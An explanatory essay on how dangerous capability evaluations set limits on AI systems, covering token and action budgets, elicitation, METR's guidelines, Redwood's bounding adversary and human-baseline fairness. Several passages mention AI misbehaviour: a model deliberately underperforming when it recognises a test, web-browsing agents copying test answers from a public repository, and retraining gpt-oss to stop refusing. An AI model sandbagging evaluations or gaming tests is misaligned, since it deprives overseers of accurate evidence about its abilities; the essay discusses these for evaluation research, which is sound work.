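# Should dangerous capability evaluations impose or remove human-like limits on AI systems?

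## What dangerous capability evaluations measure and which limits they set

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do, or help someone do, something that could cause serious harm. The harms include cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds psychological manipulation, deception, AI research and development, and autonomy without constraints. Researchers use separate propensity evaluations to study how likely a system is to use an ability of its own accord, but a model with no bad aims can still cause harm by obeying a malicious user.

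A skill counts as a dangerous capability only when it weakens a real obstacle on a credible path to harm, according to CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an introduction from a Washington think tank. An evaluator therefore has to name the harmful outcome, the person or group who might pursue it, and what they already have. The results also depend heavily on the choice of task. In one study that CSIS recounts, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus as those with only the internet. But a laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, found no significant effect on completing the multi-stage work itself.

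Developers run such tests before they release a model, and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies increasingly rely on outside evaluators as well. The results inform decisions through capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of company policies by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, lists the measures companies tie to their thresholds: protection of the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) against theft, restrictions on use, and conditions for halting deployment. Crossing a threshold can also lead to more testing, according to *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) by the Frontier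 Model Forum, an industry body.

OpenAI's model Astra went through this process in the summer of 2026. In early August, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was pausing some work because it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in the upcoming model. By 2 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of its safety policy, according to *OpenAI’s Astra Crosses ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days* (Kovacs, 2026). That level applies when a model can independently find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities, which are software flaws unknown to defenders, across many well-defended systems.

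In August, then, OpenAI acted on a capability it could not rule out. To rule one out, an evaluator has to point to failures, and a failure is good evidence only if the test gave the system a fair chance to succeed. Whether the chance was fair depends on the limits the test imposed.

### One task from prompt to score

In a harmless invented task, the AI system being tested has to book a room for a chess club on eight Tuesday evenings in a row, with at least twenty seats, at the lowest total price. The test designers build a copy of a town's booking website, fill it with rooms and prices, and add simulated customers who also book rooms.

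A language model by itself only produces text, so the designers put it in a scaffold (some sources call it a harness), which is software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop for acting. The model and scaffold together form an AI agent. The scaffold sends the model a prompt with the club's wishes and a list of tools. The model writes a step, such as opening the page for a certain room, and the scaffold carries it out and returns the new page. This repeats until the model marks the job as finished or the run reaches a limit. A program then checks the site's database and gives a score of 1 for eight correct bookings at the lowest price and 0 for anything else.

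The designers have already made several choices that affect the result. One is which scaffold to use; the coding benchmark in *SWE-Nexus* (2026) runs its models in three. Another is the form of input. The scaffold can give the model each page as a picture, which is what a person would see, or as text with every button labelled. It could even let the model query the list of rooms directly, so that a few lines of code replace an hour of clicking.

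Tools make a similar difference. A model with a Python interpreter can compare every combination of rooms exactly, while a model without one has to do the arithmetic in text. Evaluators sometimes withhold a tool to keep the test valid. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, recommends switching off internet access when the task does not need it, because models may search for the answers online.

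Evaluations also set limits on quantity. An action budget is the number of moves a system may make in the environment before the test stops it, such as sixty clicks on the booking site. Real tests count moves in different units. *SWE-Nexus* allows 200 turns, where each turn is one call to the model. The robot tests in *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) allow the agent to write 40 pieces of code for most tasks and 100 for some longer ones. An agent that may write a short program in each turn can do much more in sixty turns than one that may only click once per turn.

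A token budget limits how much text a system may read and write during one attempt, measured in tokens, the small units of text that models process. It can run out early because in a simple loop the model rereads the whole history at every turn. Suppose each turn adds 2,000 tokens to the history. Turn *n* uses 2,000 × *n* tokens, and the first *n* turns together use 1,000 × *n*(*n* + 1). After fifty turns the history is only 100,000 tokens long, but the model has used 2.55 million. With a budget of 500,000 tokens, the booking agent would run out during its 22nd turn, and at one click per turn it would never reach the limit of sixty clicks. Some evaluators avoid this effect by counting only what the model writes, which is an option in Inspect, the testing software of the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Budgets vary enormously. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier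 LLM Evaluation*, a UK AISI study, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) give 16,000 tokens as the usual budget for one set of medical questions, and allowed 100 million on a simulated network for attack exercises.

Wall-clock time is the time that passes on an ordinary clock. If the booking agent has thirty minutes and its model runs on a busy server, some of that time is spent waiting in a queue, which has nothing to do with the model's ability. The Inspect manual, UK AISI's *Setting Limits*, therefore describes a separate limit on working time that excludes most such waits.

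Latency is the delay between an event and the system's response to it. In a test where the model books rooms on a website, a simulated customer may take a room while the model is still working out its next click. The test's designers can let the website keep running during that time, so that a slow model may lose rooms, or pause it between moves so that thinking time has no effect. They can also add a delay to hold a fast system to human reaction time.

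Memory limits come from the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* uses a window of 65,536 tokens and ends any episode that exceeds it. The alternative is compaction, in which the scaffold replaces the earlier part of a long session with a summary so that the model can continue working. McFadyen and colleagues' scaffold did this whenever the running text passed 130,000 tokens. In the booking agent's case, the summary may omit the price of a room it looked at early on.

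The last limit is the number of attempts. *SWE-Nexus* reports results for one attempt and for four, counting a task as solved in the second case if any of the four attempts solves it. For an agent with a 30% chance of success on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in four is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. Extra attempts help even more with oracle feedback, which means telling the system during the test whether its submitted answer is correct. McFadyen and colleagues ran their main experiment with and without oracle feedback, allowing up to 999 submissions per run. Without it, the model learned only that the test had saved its answer. With it, the booking agent could keep submitting plausible sets of rooms until one passed.

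### Why a failure has two explanations

All of this fits in a short expression:

*S* = *f*(*M*, *T*, *C*)

Here *S* is the expected score, *M* the model, *T* the task and *C* all the test conditions listed above: action budget, token budget, clock time, latency, attempts (with or without feedback), memory, tools, scaffold and form of input. For a pass-or-fail task, *S* is the probability of passing. A published score is an estimate of *S* from a finite number of runs, usually averaged over many tasks. It holds only for the *C* that produced it, though people tend to quote it as a property of *M* alone.

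Suppose the booking agent reaches its sixtieth click with six of the eight evenings booked, and scores 0. It may lack the ability, having misread how the site adds cleaning fees, and would have chosen the wrong rooms however long it continued. *S* would then stay near zero under any conditions. Or it may have been booking correctly and run out of clicks, in which case *S* would be low at sixty clicks but high at ninety. The database check gives 0 either way. Real evaluations can have the same problem, since Inspect scores runs that hit a limit like any others, and its manual warns that they "nearly always" count as incorrect. McFadyen and colleagues compare a tight budget to testing a human expert under severe time pressure.

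Evaluators can check whether a limit caused a failure by reading the record of the run to see whether the limit ended it, and by running the task again with a larger budget. If the agent still fails at 600 clicks, inability becomes the likelier explanation, though some other condition may be in the way, such as a screenshot too coarse to read. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), an international testing exercise, avoided new runs by rescoring finished ones at a range of token limits, counting a success only if the run had used no more tokens than the limit. For one model on Cybench, a set of security exercises, a much larger budget brought a negligible gain, so a tight budget does not always explain failure. Rescoring cannot show whether an agent would have succeeded with a larger budget than the original runs allowed.

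Successes are easier to interpret than failures. If the agent books the right rooms within sixty clicks without cheating, it can do the task under those conditions. It can most likely do it under looser limits too, although longer runs sometimes make performance worse. For example, an agent with extra time may reconsider a correct booking and change it.

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can in a test. In the expression above, it is the search for the *C* that gives the highest *S*. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists better prompts, external tools, choosing the best of several answers, scaffolds, and groups of models that criticise one another. It cites research in which such techniques raised performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. Some evaluators use the word more broadly. For the International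 Network, elicitation aims at whatever level of performance the evaluator set out to measure, which need not be the upper bound.

### Three reasons for setting a limit

Some evaluations limit an AI system to match the conditions of a human baseline, which is the measured performance of people on the same task. If volunteers had thirty minutes, a browser and one try at the chess club's bookings, an evaluator who wants a like-for-like comparison gives the system the same. Evaluators can also use human performance as a measure without limiting the system to human speed. For example, a model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that it completes at a stated success rate. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

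Evaluators set other limits to match real use. The International Network's guidance calls this aim external validity and recommends that evaluations reflect, as far as is practical, the conditions under which people will use the model. For the booking agent, that means giving it the tools, budget and website access that a club or company would.

Evaluations also set limits to save money and to compare models fairly. *SWE-Nexus* tests 12 models on 600 tasks with three scaffolds, so one attempt at each combination takes 21,600 runs. If each lasted its full 6,600 seconds, the runs would take 39,600 hours of machine time. *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a test of how well models use tools, gives every model the same prompt, tools and number of tool calls, and no help tailored to any one model, so that differences in score come from the models. Identical settings can still mislead, because a prompt that works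 well for one model may work badly for another. Outside evaluators also work under limits they did not choose. Charnock and colleagues found that they often get little time and restricted access to the model.

The International Network names comparability, external validity and cost control as aims for a test protocol, following *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft that NIST, the US standards agency, opened for comment. The Network does not list matching human conditions as an aim, but it recommends human baselines where an evaluator wants a point of comparison.

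Realistic limits, meaning those a system would face once deployed, are easily confused with human-like limits but can be looser or tighter. Once deployed, the booking agent could query the booking system directly instead of clicking through a screen at human speed, open every room's page at once, and run through the night in fifty copies. Its realistic limits could also be tighter than human-like ones, if the website blocks rapid requests or the club will pay for only two dollars' worth of computing. The gap between realistic and human-like limits is probably widest in cybersecurity, where whole operations take place online and, according to CSIS, models can already find and exploit flaws faster and on a larger scale than teams of experts. In biology, laboratory work and the supply of materials still limit the pace.

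Each task also has more than one realistic setting. According to UK AISI's elicitation protocol, malicious users differ in technical skill, knowledge of the field and the computing power they can afford. A state agency, for example, would run the same model under very different conditions from a lone amateur.

### Four positions

One position is that evaluators should remove limits as far as they can, so that the result approaches what the strongest user could achieve. A second is that they should hold AI systems to human-like limits when comparing their abilities with people's. A third is that the limits should match the conditions under which people will use the system. A fourth is that evaluators should test at several settings and, instead of a single score, publish a capability curve that plots the score against the resources allowed.

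## The case for removing limits: measure what the strongest user could achieve

A developer who releases a model without extra safeguards relies on the claim that nobody could use it to cause a certain kind of harm. Supporting that claim requires an upper bound on what the model can do. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), a personal post by a METR researcher, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all justify releasing their models partly by pointing to upper bounds on the risk.

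However, a test gives only a lower bound on a model's capability, because a failure may come from the test conditions. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from cybersecurity. On the benchmark CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of buffer overflow vulnerabilities, a common type of memory error. Project Naptime then put the same model in a new scaffold, and it exploited 71% of them in a single attempt, about 14 times the first score, and 100% with several attempts.

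Users can keep improving a model's scaffold and settings after its release. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, list five things an attacker can change: the number of attempts, the number of turns in each attempt, the prompt, the scaffold's workflow, and the model itself, through further training on its own successes. Using at most eight GPU-hours (roughly one high-end AI chip running for a working day) and no outside help, they raised an agent's success rate on exercises from a high-school security competition by more than 40% relative to its starting rate. Of the seven earlier evaluations in their comparison, one varied both attempts and turns, and none varied the other three.

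Some releases are also irreversible. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can watch how people use it and withdraw it if someone finds a dangerous way to improve it. Once the weights are public, anyone can keep a copy, so testing before release has to cover whatever people may later do to that copy.

These four steps imply that evaluators should remove every limit that a capable adversary could remove. They would drop a cap of sixty clicks, a thirty-minute clock or an added delay to match human reactions, since no attacker would accept these voluntarily. Limits that the target imposes should stay. Wei and colleagues note that a login page may lock an account after several wrong passwords, which leaves an attacker little room for retries, while someone studying a program on their own computer can start again as often as they like. A test of the login attack should therefore keep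 the limit on attempts.

Users can also remove a model's refusals, at least when its weights are public. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested gpt-oss before publishing the weights. The researchers acted as an adversary with technical skill, good training software and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. They trained the model to stop refusing, then trained it further on biology and security tasks. On one set of long-form biology questions, the release version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version scored above the human experts. The retrained version still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. Overall it did worse than o3, an OpenAI model that the company had placed below its "High" risk level, and this contributed to the decision to publish.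 Testing without the usual limits can therefore provide reassuring evidence about a model's risks, and that evidence is stronger than a low score caused by refusals.

### METR's elicitation guidelines

METR's procedure for this kind of test is meant to estimate what people could plausibly get out of a model with a moderate amount of further work, without making the evaluator do all of that work first. The evaluator tries out improvements on a development set of tasks, then measures the final score on a separate test set.

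The evaluator first gives the model basic training in following instructions, using tools and acting as an agent. The scaffold must at least let the model reason step by step, use a command line and handle tasks too long for its context window. If several versions of the model or scaffold exist, METR asks for the highest-performing one. The evaluator can run them all and take the best result, or run a few and explain why those should be the strongest. This stops a developer from testing a cautious product version when it also has a stronger one.

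The evaluator then reads the failed runs and sorts the causes into three categories.

| Category | How to recognise it | Examples | What to do on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious failure | A small fix removes it, and the same fix works for nearly all tasks | The scaffold cuts off the instructions; the model refuses on ethical grounds; the model submits unchecked work with plenty of budget left | Fix the cause and rerun, patch the run and continue, or count it as a success |
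| "Real" failure | No obvious fix exists | The model misunderstands a difficult technical idea; it loses track of earlier information | Leave it as a failure, after an honest attempt to cure it on the development set |
| Tradeoff | An easy fix for this task might cause trouble on others | The model checks each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens; the browsing tool misreads certain websites | Treat it as spurious, or try a general fix on the development set and leave what remains |

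Many failures caused by a test's limits count as spurious under this scheme. METR's examples include an incorrect token or time limit that ends a run early, a queue for the model that makes it miss something in a real-time task, and a website that blocks the agent for behaving like a bot. If the chess club's booking agent lost a room while waiting for a busy server, the evaluator would have to fix the problem instead of recording a zero. But when a model cannot compress a long task into its context window without losing something important, METR counts the failure as real, even though a better scaffold might prevent the failure.

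Evaluators may stop once they have fixed every spurious failure and have either dealt with all other major types of failure or fixed the five most important causes and found new ones still appearing. They must record the cause of each failed run, so that an outsider can use the transcripts to check their classifications.

METR makes it much harder to discount a success than a failure. To attribute a surprisingly high score to memorisation, the evaluator needs specific evidence, such as long verbatim passages from a known solution. The evaluator may change and rerun a suspect task only if it has a clear bug, or if new human runs show that it has become much easier. If the total score drops noticeably after researchers exclude or repeat runs, METR treats that as a sign of gaming. The imbalance is deliberate, because a developer who wants a low score has a motive to explain successes away. It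 does bias some results upwards. When an agent refuses at the first step and its run is counted as a success, the score ignores the chance that it would have failed at a later step.

At the end, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that any margin they have added for future improvement is large enough. METR suggests having another team try to beat the score later to test the first claim.

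The guidelines set no size for the margin. In an accompanying protocol for testing autonomous abilities, METR (2024) asks developers to adjust the score for further elicitation or scaling before they compare it with a threshold. The protocol sorts tasks into levels, where level 0 holds tasks that take a person one to four minutes and each further level holds tasks four times as long. Adding up the model's average success rates across the levels gives a number *L*, which converts into a horizon in hours:

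*H* = 4^*L* / 60

Suppose a model passes everything in the two lowest levels and half of the third. Then *L* is 2.5 and *H* is 32 minutes, below the one hour that METR then suggested as a very conservative safety threshold. If someone later wrote a scaffold that let the model pass the rest of the third level, *L* would rise to 3 and *H* to 64 minutes. A margin of less than half a level would not have covered this increase.

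Developers have been vague about such margins. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's policy 25% on this point because the company promised to allow for future improvements without saying how much. When METR published its guidelines, it had not yet run a full evaluation with them and described them as informed guesses.

METR's protocol also keeps one limit that an attacker could lift, which is the token budget. The budget should be worth at least twice what the task would cost in human labour. METR concedes that a model able to do dangerous work at twenty times the human cost might still be a concern, but it chose a lower minimum because the agents of 2024 generally made poor use of much larger budgets.

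### A stand-in for the attacker

The phrase "every limit that a capable adversary could remove" does not specify which adversary. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a paper from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, offers a way to settle this. Evaluators cannot test every person who might misuse a model, so they replace those people with a "bounding adversary", a stand-in at least as dangerous as anyone it represents. If the stand-in fails to cause harm with the model, the others should fail too.

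In the notation used earlier, where a score depends on the model *M*, the task *T* and the conditions *C*, let *C*ₐ be the best conditions that an attacker *a* can arrange and *C*ᵣ the best that the stand-in can arrange. The argument then needs

*f*(*M*, *T*, *C*ₐ) ≤ *f*(*M*, *T*, *C*ᵣ) for every attacker *a* in the group.

The test measures only the right-hand side. To justify the inequality, evaluators have to compare the testers' labour and skill with the attackers'. Redwood's example is a red team, a group hired to play the attackers, of 100 full-time contractors. It would probably outnumber all the lone terrorists likely to attempt such an attack and have more skill per person. Better scaffolds published later would not necessarily overturn the comparison, because the red team can read the same publications.

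Using a team to stand in for a certain group of users lets evaluators ask what that group could do with a model. They don't have to work out everything the model could ever do, which would be impossible. The stand-in also gives them a reason for each limit they keep. For instance, a team that represents lone amateurs may have to work without a data centre.

Redwood has a second kind of stand-in for cases where the danger comes from the model rather than from a human attacker. The developer builds a model that behaves as badly as the untrusted one might in deployment. This stand-in is harder to justify because nobody can compare the two models' skill by counting staff.

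The results can become outdated as techniques improve. Redwood doubts that any developer could match the whole machine learning research community, whose combined work may make an old model much more dangerous. It recommends forecasting improvements and repeating the test as scaffolds and training methods advance. Retesting works as long as the model stays secure on the developer's servers, where the developer can still respond. Once the weights are published, a retest may reveal a danger too late to act on it, so the first test has to include a margin for improvements others make over the following years.

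### How much later improvements add

The best-known attempt to measure such improvements dates from December 2023. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, surveyed techniques that people apply after a model's main training, from better prompts to further training on selected data. To compare gains on different benchmarks they converted each into a "compute-equivalent gain". If a model trained with compute *C* reaches a certain score only with the technique, and a model without the technique would need compute *C*′ to reach it, the gain is *C*′/*C*. (Here *C* is an amount of computing and has nothing to do with test conditions.)

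For example, a model with 6 billion parameters wrote 100 answers to each maths problem, and a second model, specially trained for the task, picked the best one. Together they outscored a model with 175 billion parameters that took about 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain was more than 26. Most of the techniques in the survey had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. The further training they required typically used less than 1% of the compute of the original training, but applying them could greatly increase the compute needed to run the model. Picking among 100 answers multiplied it by about 200.

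Davidson and colleagues advised evaluators to use the best available techniques, treat the result as a lower bound, and trigger safeguards early. Anthropic's policy that year already included such a margin by counting a task as passed if the model succeeded one time in ten. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* repeated the estimate and suggested that policy may need to anticipate such gains.

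The numbers are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, took each estimate from a single paper, and warned that researchers tend to report the benchmarks on which their technique does best. Their figure for step-by-step reasoning fell sharply when they used data from other models. They also expected diminishing returns from combining techniques, so multiplying the gains together would probably overstate the combined effect.

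Later results were more mixed. METR (2024) ran GPT-4 on 195 fairly easy agent tasks. The base model succeeded on about 5%, and OpenAI's post-training raised this to 30%. METR then added better tools, better prompts and a second model that picked the best of eight possible actions at each step. Together these raised the score to 38%, but the gain was not statistically significant. Two popular open-source scaffolds did worse than METR's simplest one.

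Two years later, METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that the developers' own coding scaffolds did not beat METR's general-purpose ones. Anthropic's Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of statistical resamples with Claude Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's Codex came out ahead in only 14.5% with GPT-5. Wallace and colleagues also saw no improvement when they let several copies of gpt-oss answer a biology question and took the most popular answer.

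The large gains seem to come from poor starting points, such as a raw model, a thin scaffold or a model that refuses. Outsiders have added much less to models that developers had already trained to work as agents. This is somewhat reassuring for evaluators who start from the best version, as METR asks them to. But METR's two experiments used general tasks, and METR suspected that more easy improvements might remain in dangerous fields, which developers have less reason to train for. A multiplier from 2023 is therefore a bad basis for a margin today, and evaluators would do better to measure the gap for each new model on the kind of task that worries them.

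### Objections

Barnett and Thiergart use the Naptime example to argue against relying on evaluations for upper bounds at all. Evaluators have no principled way to tell whether a model has shown its best, so removing artificial limits only raises the lower bound. They accept that evaluators could in principle assess misuse if the evaluators were better than attackers at finding dangerous abilities. This is the same as Redwood's condition, and they think current evaluations very likely fail it. Attackers with stolen or published weights are in nearly the same position as the evaluators, and a state may have more resources. When an AI system acts on its own, there is no human attacker to outdo, and the system might use abilities that no evaluator found. A model might also underperform deliberately when it recognises a test, in which case loosening limits alone would not reveal what it can do.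 *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) adds that evaluators cannot certify a difference in ability that they cannot perceive.

These are strong reasons not to call any score a ceiling, but they don't support tight limits. If every test result is a lower bound, a higher result is more useful to someone deciding on safeguards.

Strong models are also harder to evaluate because a test can't establish an upper limit on the ability of a model that passes it. Claude Opus 4.6, the example in the METR researcher's post, succeeded on more than 80% of METR's tasks. Its estimated time horizon was 12 hours, but the upper end of the confidence interval was 60 hours. Anthropic had used tests to rule out a certain level of research ability in earlier models, but this model scored too high for those tests to rule it out, so the company relied on a survey of 16 of its own researchers. Harder tests are expensive: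 the researcher estimates that two human baselines for each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars. Removing limits makes this problem arise sooner, because models then pass more of the existing tests.

Evaluators also have limited time and money, while attackers can keep trying for years. METR's protocol aims for about a month of work costing under two million dollars. If a developer's team cannot make a model much stronger in a month, METR considers that moderately good evidence that others will not do so without a large effort. But the team may have missed a simple trick, and progress elsewhere may later make the improvement easy.

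Evaluators with a limited budget can run fewer tasks and spend more on each. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that measuring average performance requires large samples, but that a few expensive runs can show what an agent manages at its best. They spent about $1,000 on having an agent build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. However, one success is weak evidence of how often the agent would succeed again. How much this matters depends on the threat. An agent that completes each of two independent routine steps 10% of the time will complete both only 1% of the time, which is partly why METR averages over runs. For a task like building a weapon, where one success among many attempts could be enough, METR would rather give the agent ten times the budget and let it decide how to spend it.

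Finally, a high score may partly reflect the evaluator's contribution. In the App Store test, the agent could not find some login details it had stored, and a person had to step in. Kapoor and colleagues accept that such help makes it harder to separate the agent's achievement from the human's, but it also gets the agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested. Training raises the same doubt. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) uses "elicitation" only for training that makes a model do more reliably what it could already do, and "creation" for training that expands what the model can do.

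The distinction matters less for decisions about misuse. If an attacker could carry out the same training, the danger is the same whatever the training is called. Evaluators do have to avoid giving the model help that an attacker would not have. METR's guidelines allow a general fact in every prompt, such as the current date, but not a hint that solves one task. Wei and colleagues barred outside knowledge from their experiment so that any gain would come from the model. Oracle feedback is often fair in cybersecurity, because an attacker who gets into a system usually knows it at once.

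Removing limits also gives agents more ways to pass a test without the skill it is meant to measure. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes web-browsing agents that came across the test's data in a public repository and copied the answers. Evaluators who give agents internet access therefore have to read the logs before they accept a success as genuine.

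Wallace and colleagues faced a subtler form of the problem, because some of the biology data they used to strengthen gpt-oss took more expertise to assemble than a novice would probably have. This made their result a safer upper estimate of the danger from novices, but a poorer guide to what a novice would actually achieve. If the model had scored high, OpenAI would have needed another test, with only a novice's resources, to learn whether this was a false alarm.

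## The case for human-like limits: compare ability on equal terms

Developers often define capability thresholds in terms of what people can do. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, Anthropic and OpenAI both treat an AI system that could automate a junior AI researcher's work as high risk. To find out whether a model has reached such a threshold, an evaluator has to compare it with people, and the result depends on how the model and the people each took the test.

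*HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how large this effect can be. It asked 153 people questions about images from ten published benchmarks. Some images appeared for only 80 milliseconds, and others for as long as the participant liked. The question came either before or after the image. Of 20 AI models, 13 scored higher than people who saw the image for 80 milliseconds before reading the question, but only 6 scored higher than people who read the question first and had unlimited time with the image.

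The case for human-like limits starts from results like this. A claim that a model is better or worse than people means little if the model and the people worked under different conditions, so evaluators should match the conditions before comparing them.

### Performance and competence

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, draws the argument from cognitive science, which distinguishes competence, what a system knows or has the internal capacity to do, from performance, what it does when tested. Competent English speakers can lose track of a sentence with several nested clauses because they run out of working memory. Infants drop toys as if they knew nothing of gravity, yet they stare longer at objects that float without support. They seem to know that things fall but lack the motor control to show it.

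Removing such an obstacle can also confirm a real inability. Chimpanzees that grow up around English speakers do not learn to speak, but that might be because of the shape of their vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never learned the grammar. This is much better evidence about chimpanzees' capacity for language than their failure to speak.

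Firestone applies the same method to machines, mostly to programs that classify images. Changes to an image that are too small for people to notice can make these programs give absurd answers. In one experiment, researchers placed a model of the human retina in front of the classifiers and looked for changes that still fooled them. Those changes also misled people, at least when they saw the image briefly, so part of the apparent difference in understanding came from a difference in eyesight. For example, both people and the classifiers mistook a cat for a dog after the researchers altered its image.

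Researchers can also put a machine's limits on people. Some classifiers label meaningless patterns with names such as "crossword puzzle", but they must choose from a fixed list that has no option for "meaningless". When researchers made people choose from similar lists, people agreed with the classifiers more often than chance.

A comparison can be unfair even when people and machines take the same test. People can recognise an object from a small patch of a photograph until the patch shrinks below a critical size, when their accuracy collapses. Machines' accuracy declined gradually on the same patches. This difference looked fundamental, but the researchers had selected the patches using people. When another team selected patches using machines, the machines' accuracy also collapsed suddenly.

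### Handicaps that only the AI system faces

Comparing an AI system with people on equal terms often means loosening the system's limits. Suppose the chess club's booking agent ran in a scaffold that deleted its history after every click. The agent would have to work out from the current page alone which evenings it had already booked, while a human volunteer would remember. A fair comparison would let the agent keep a record.

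How much such a handicap reduces performance depends on the other limits. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) compares agents that keep what they learned from one research task to the next with agents that start afresh each time. When agents had more time per task, memory gave a smaller advantage in the final result, probably because agents without it could rediscover what they needed. However, its advantage in the first solution to each task grew. These trends are tentative because the comparison had only three repetitions at each of three time limits.

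Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the mistake of treating every failure as a lack of competence when something incidental may have caused it. In one of their examples, a study found that people outperformed language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in nested sentences. But the people, unlike the models, had received instructions, training and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen gave models a prompt with a few examples, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than people had faced.

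It can be hard to tell which obstacles are incidental to the ability being tested. Language models did well at completing patterns of letters, but their scores fell when researchers shuffled the alphabet. Critics concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Defenders replied that the shuffled version required counting positions in the alphabet, which the models did badly without a Python interpreter. Whether a fair test should supply the interpreter depends on whether counting is part of the ability being tested, and giving humans and models the same conditions cannot settle that.

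### What each side brings to the test

Testing humans and AI systems under equal conditions does not equalize the knowledge and practice they bring to the test. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that developers can get a high score on a known task by building in knowledge or adding practice. For example, a program could store the right move for an enormous number of situations in a video game and, in a new situation, copy the move from the most similar one. With unlimited data, it could master the game but have almost nothing it could apply to other tasks.

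Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills across a stated range of tasks, taking into account the system's prior knowledge, its experience, and how far the tasks differ from what it has met before. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice at tasks nobody prepared them for, the more intelligent one ends up more skilled.

OpenAI Five, which played the team video game Dota 2, is Chollet's example of skill without this kind of intelligence. It had 45,000 years' worth of practice on a version of the game with only 16 of more than 100 characters, and it beat top human players. Within days of OpenAI opening it to the public, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it.

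*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, questions whether efficient learning covers everything people mean by intelligence, though it treats such learning as one sign of it. Chollet does not claim to have found the one true definition either. These controls apply only to knowledge and practice, so they do not in themselves give evaluators a reason to slow a system down or limit its clicks. However, ARC-AGI-3, a later test in the series Chollet began, does compare how many actions AI systems and people take.

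### Kinds of fairness in games

*Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) reviewed matches between people and AI systems, and the complaints that followed, and distinguished seven kinds of fairness.

| Kind | What both sides would share | Example of a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The same information in the same form | OpenAI's Dota 2 agent received the health of every visible unit at once, while a person has to click on each |
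| Output | The same actions, speed and precision | The agent chose an ability and its exact target in one command, while a person needs key presses and imprecise mouse movements |
| Experience | The same amount of practice | OpenAI Five had far more practice than fits into a human life |
| Knowledge | The same reference material | IBM's chess computer Deep Blue used stored openings and endgames, which human players may not look up during a match |
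| Compute | The same power to calculate | The Go program AlphaGo played out possible continuations, as if it had spare boards beside it |
| Psychological | The same exposure to fear and fatigue | Garry Kasparov, who lost to Deep Blue in 1997, pointed out that the machine felt no fear and needed no rest |
| Common sense | The same everyday knowledge | A person who sees a coin, a spider and a fire can guess which to collect, attack or avoid, while most game-playing systems of the time could not |

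The mismatch in the last row favoured people, so evaluators who want equal terms would have to correct for that as well as for machine speed.

Canaan and colleagues conclude that complete fairness is impossible, because the only AI system that met every condition would essentially be a flesh-and-blood human with a human past. Some corrections would also defeat their own purpose. For example, designers could imitate nerves by adding random errors to a program's judgement in tense positions, but this would only make it play worse.

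Evaluators therefore have to choose which differences to remove. In sport, people usually call a contest unfair when something that should not affect the result gives one side a substantial advantage. Physical strength, for example, should affect weightlifting but not chess. The standard can vary even within a game, since spectators praise a human player for calculating many moves ahead but may call the same advantage unfair in a machine. Evaluators testing for dangerous capabilities have no agreed rules for deciding which advantages are unfair.

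### What a sound human baseline requires

Evaluators need to test the humans in a comparison as carefully as the AI system. McCaslin and colleagues, who draw on K. L. Wei's 2025 work on human baselines, ask developers to report how many people took the test, their qualifications and how the developer recruited them. "Expert" is too vague a description, because someone can be an expert in biology but know little about the threat in question. Developers should also state how much time participants had and used, which tools they could use and what motivated them to do well.

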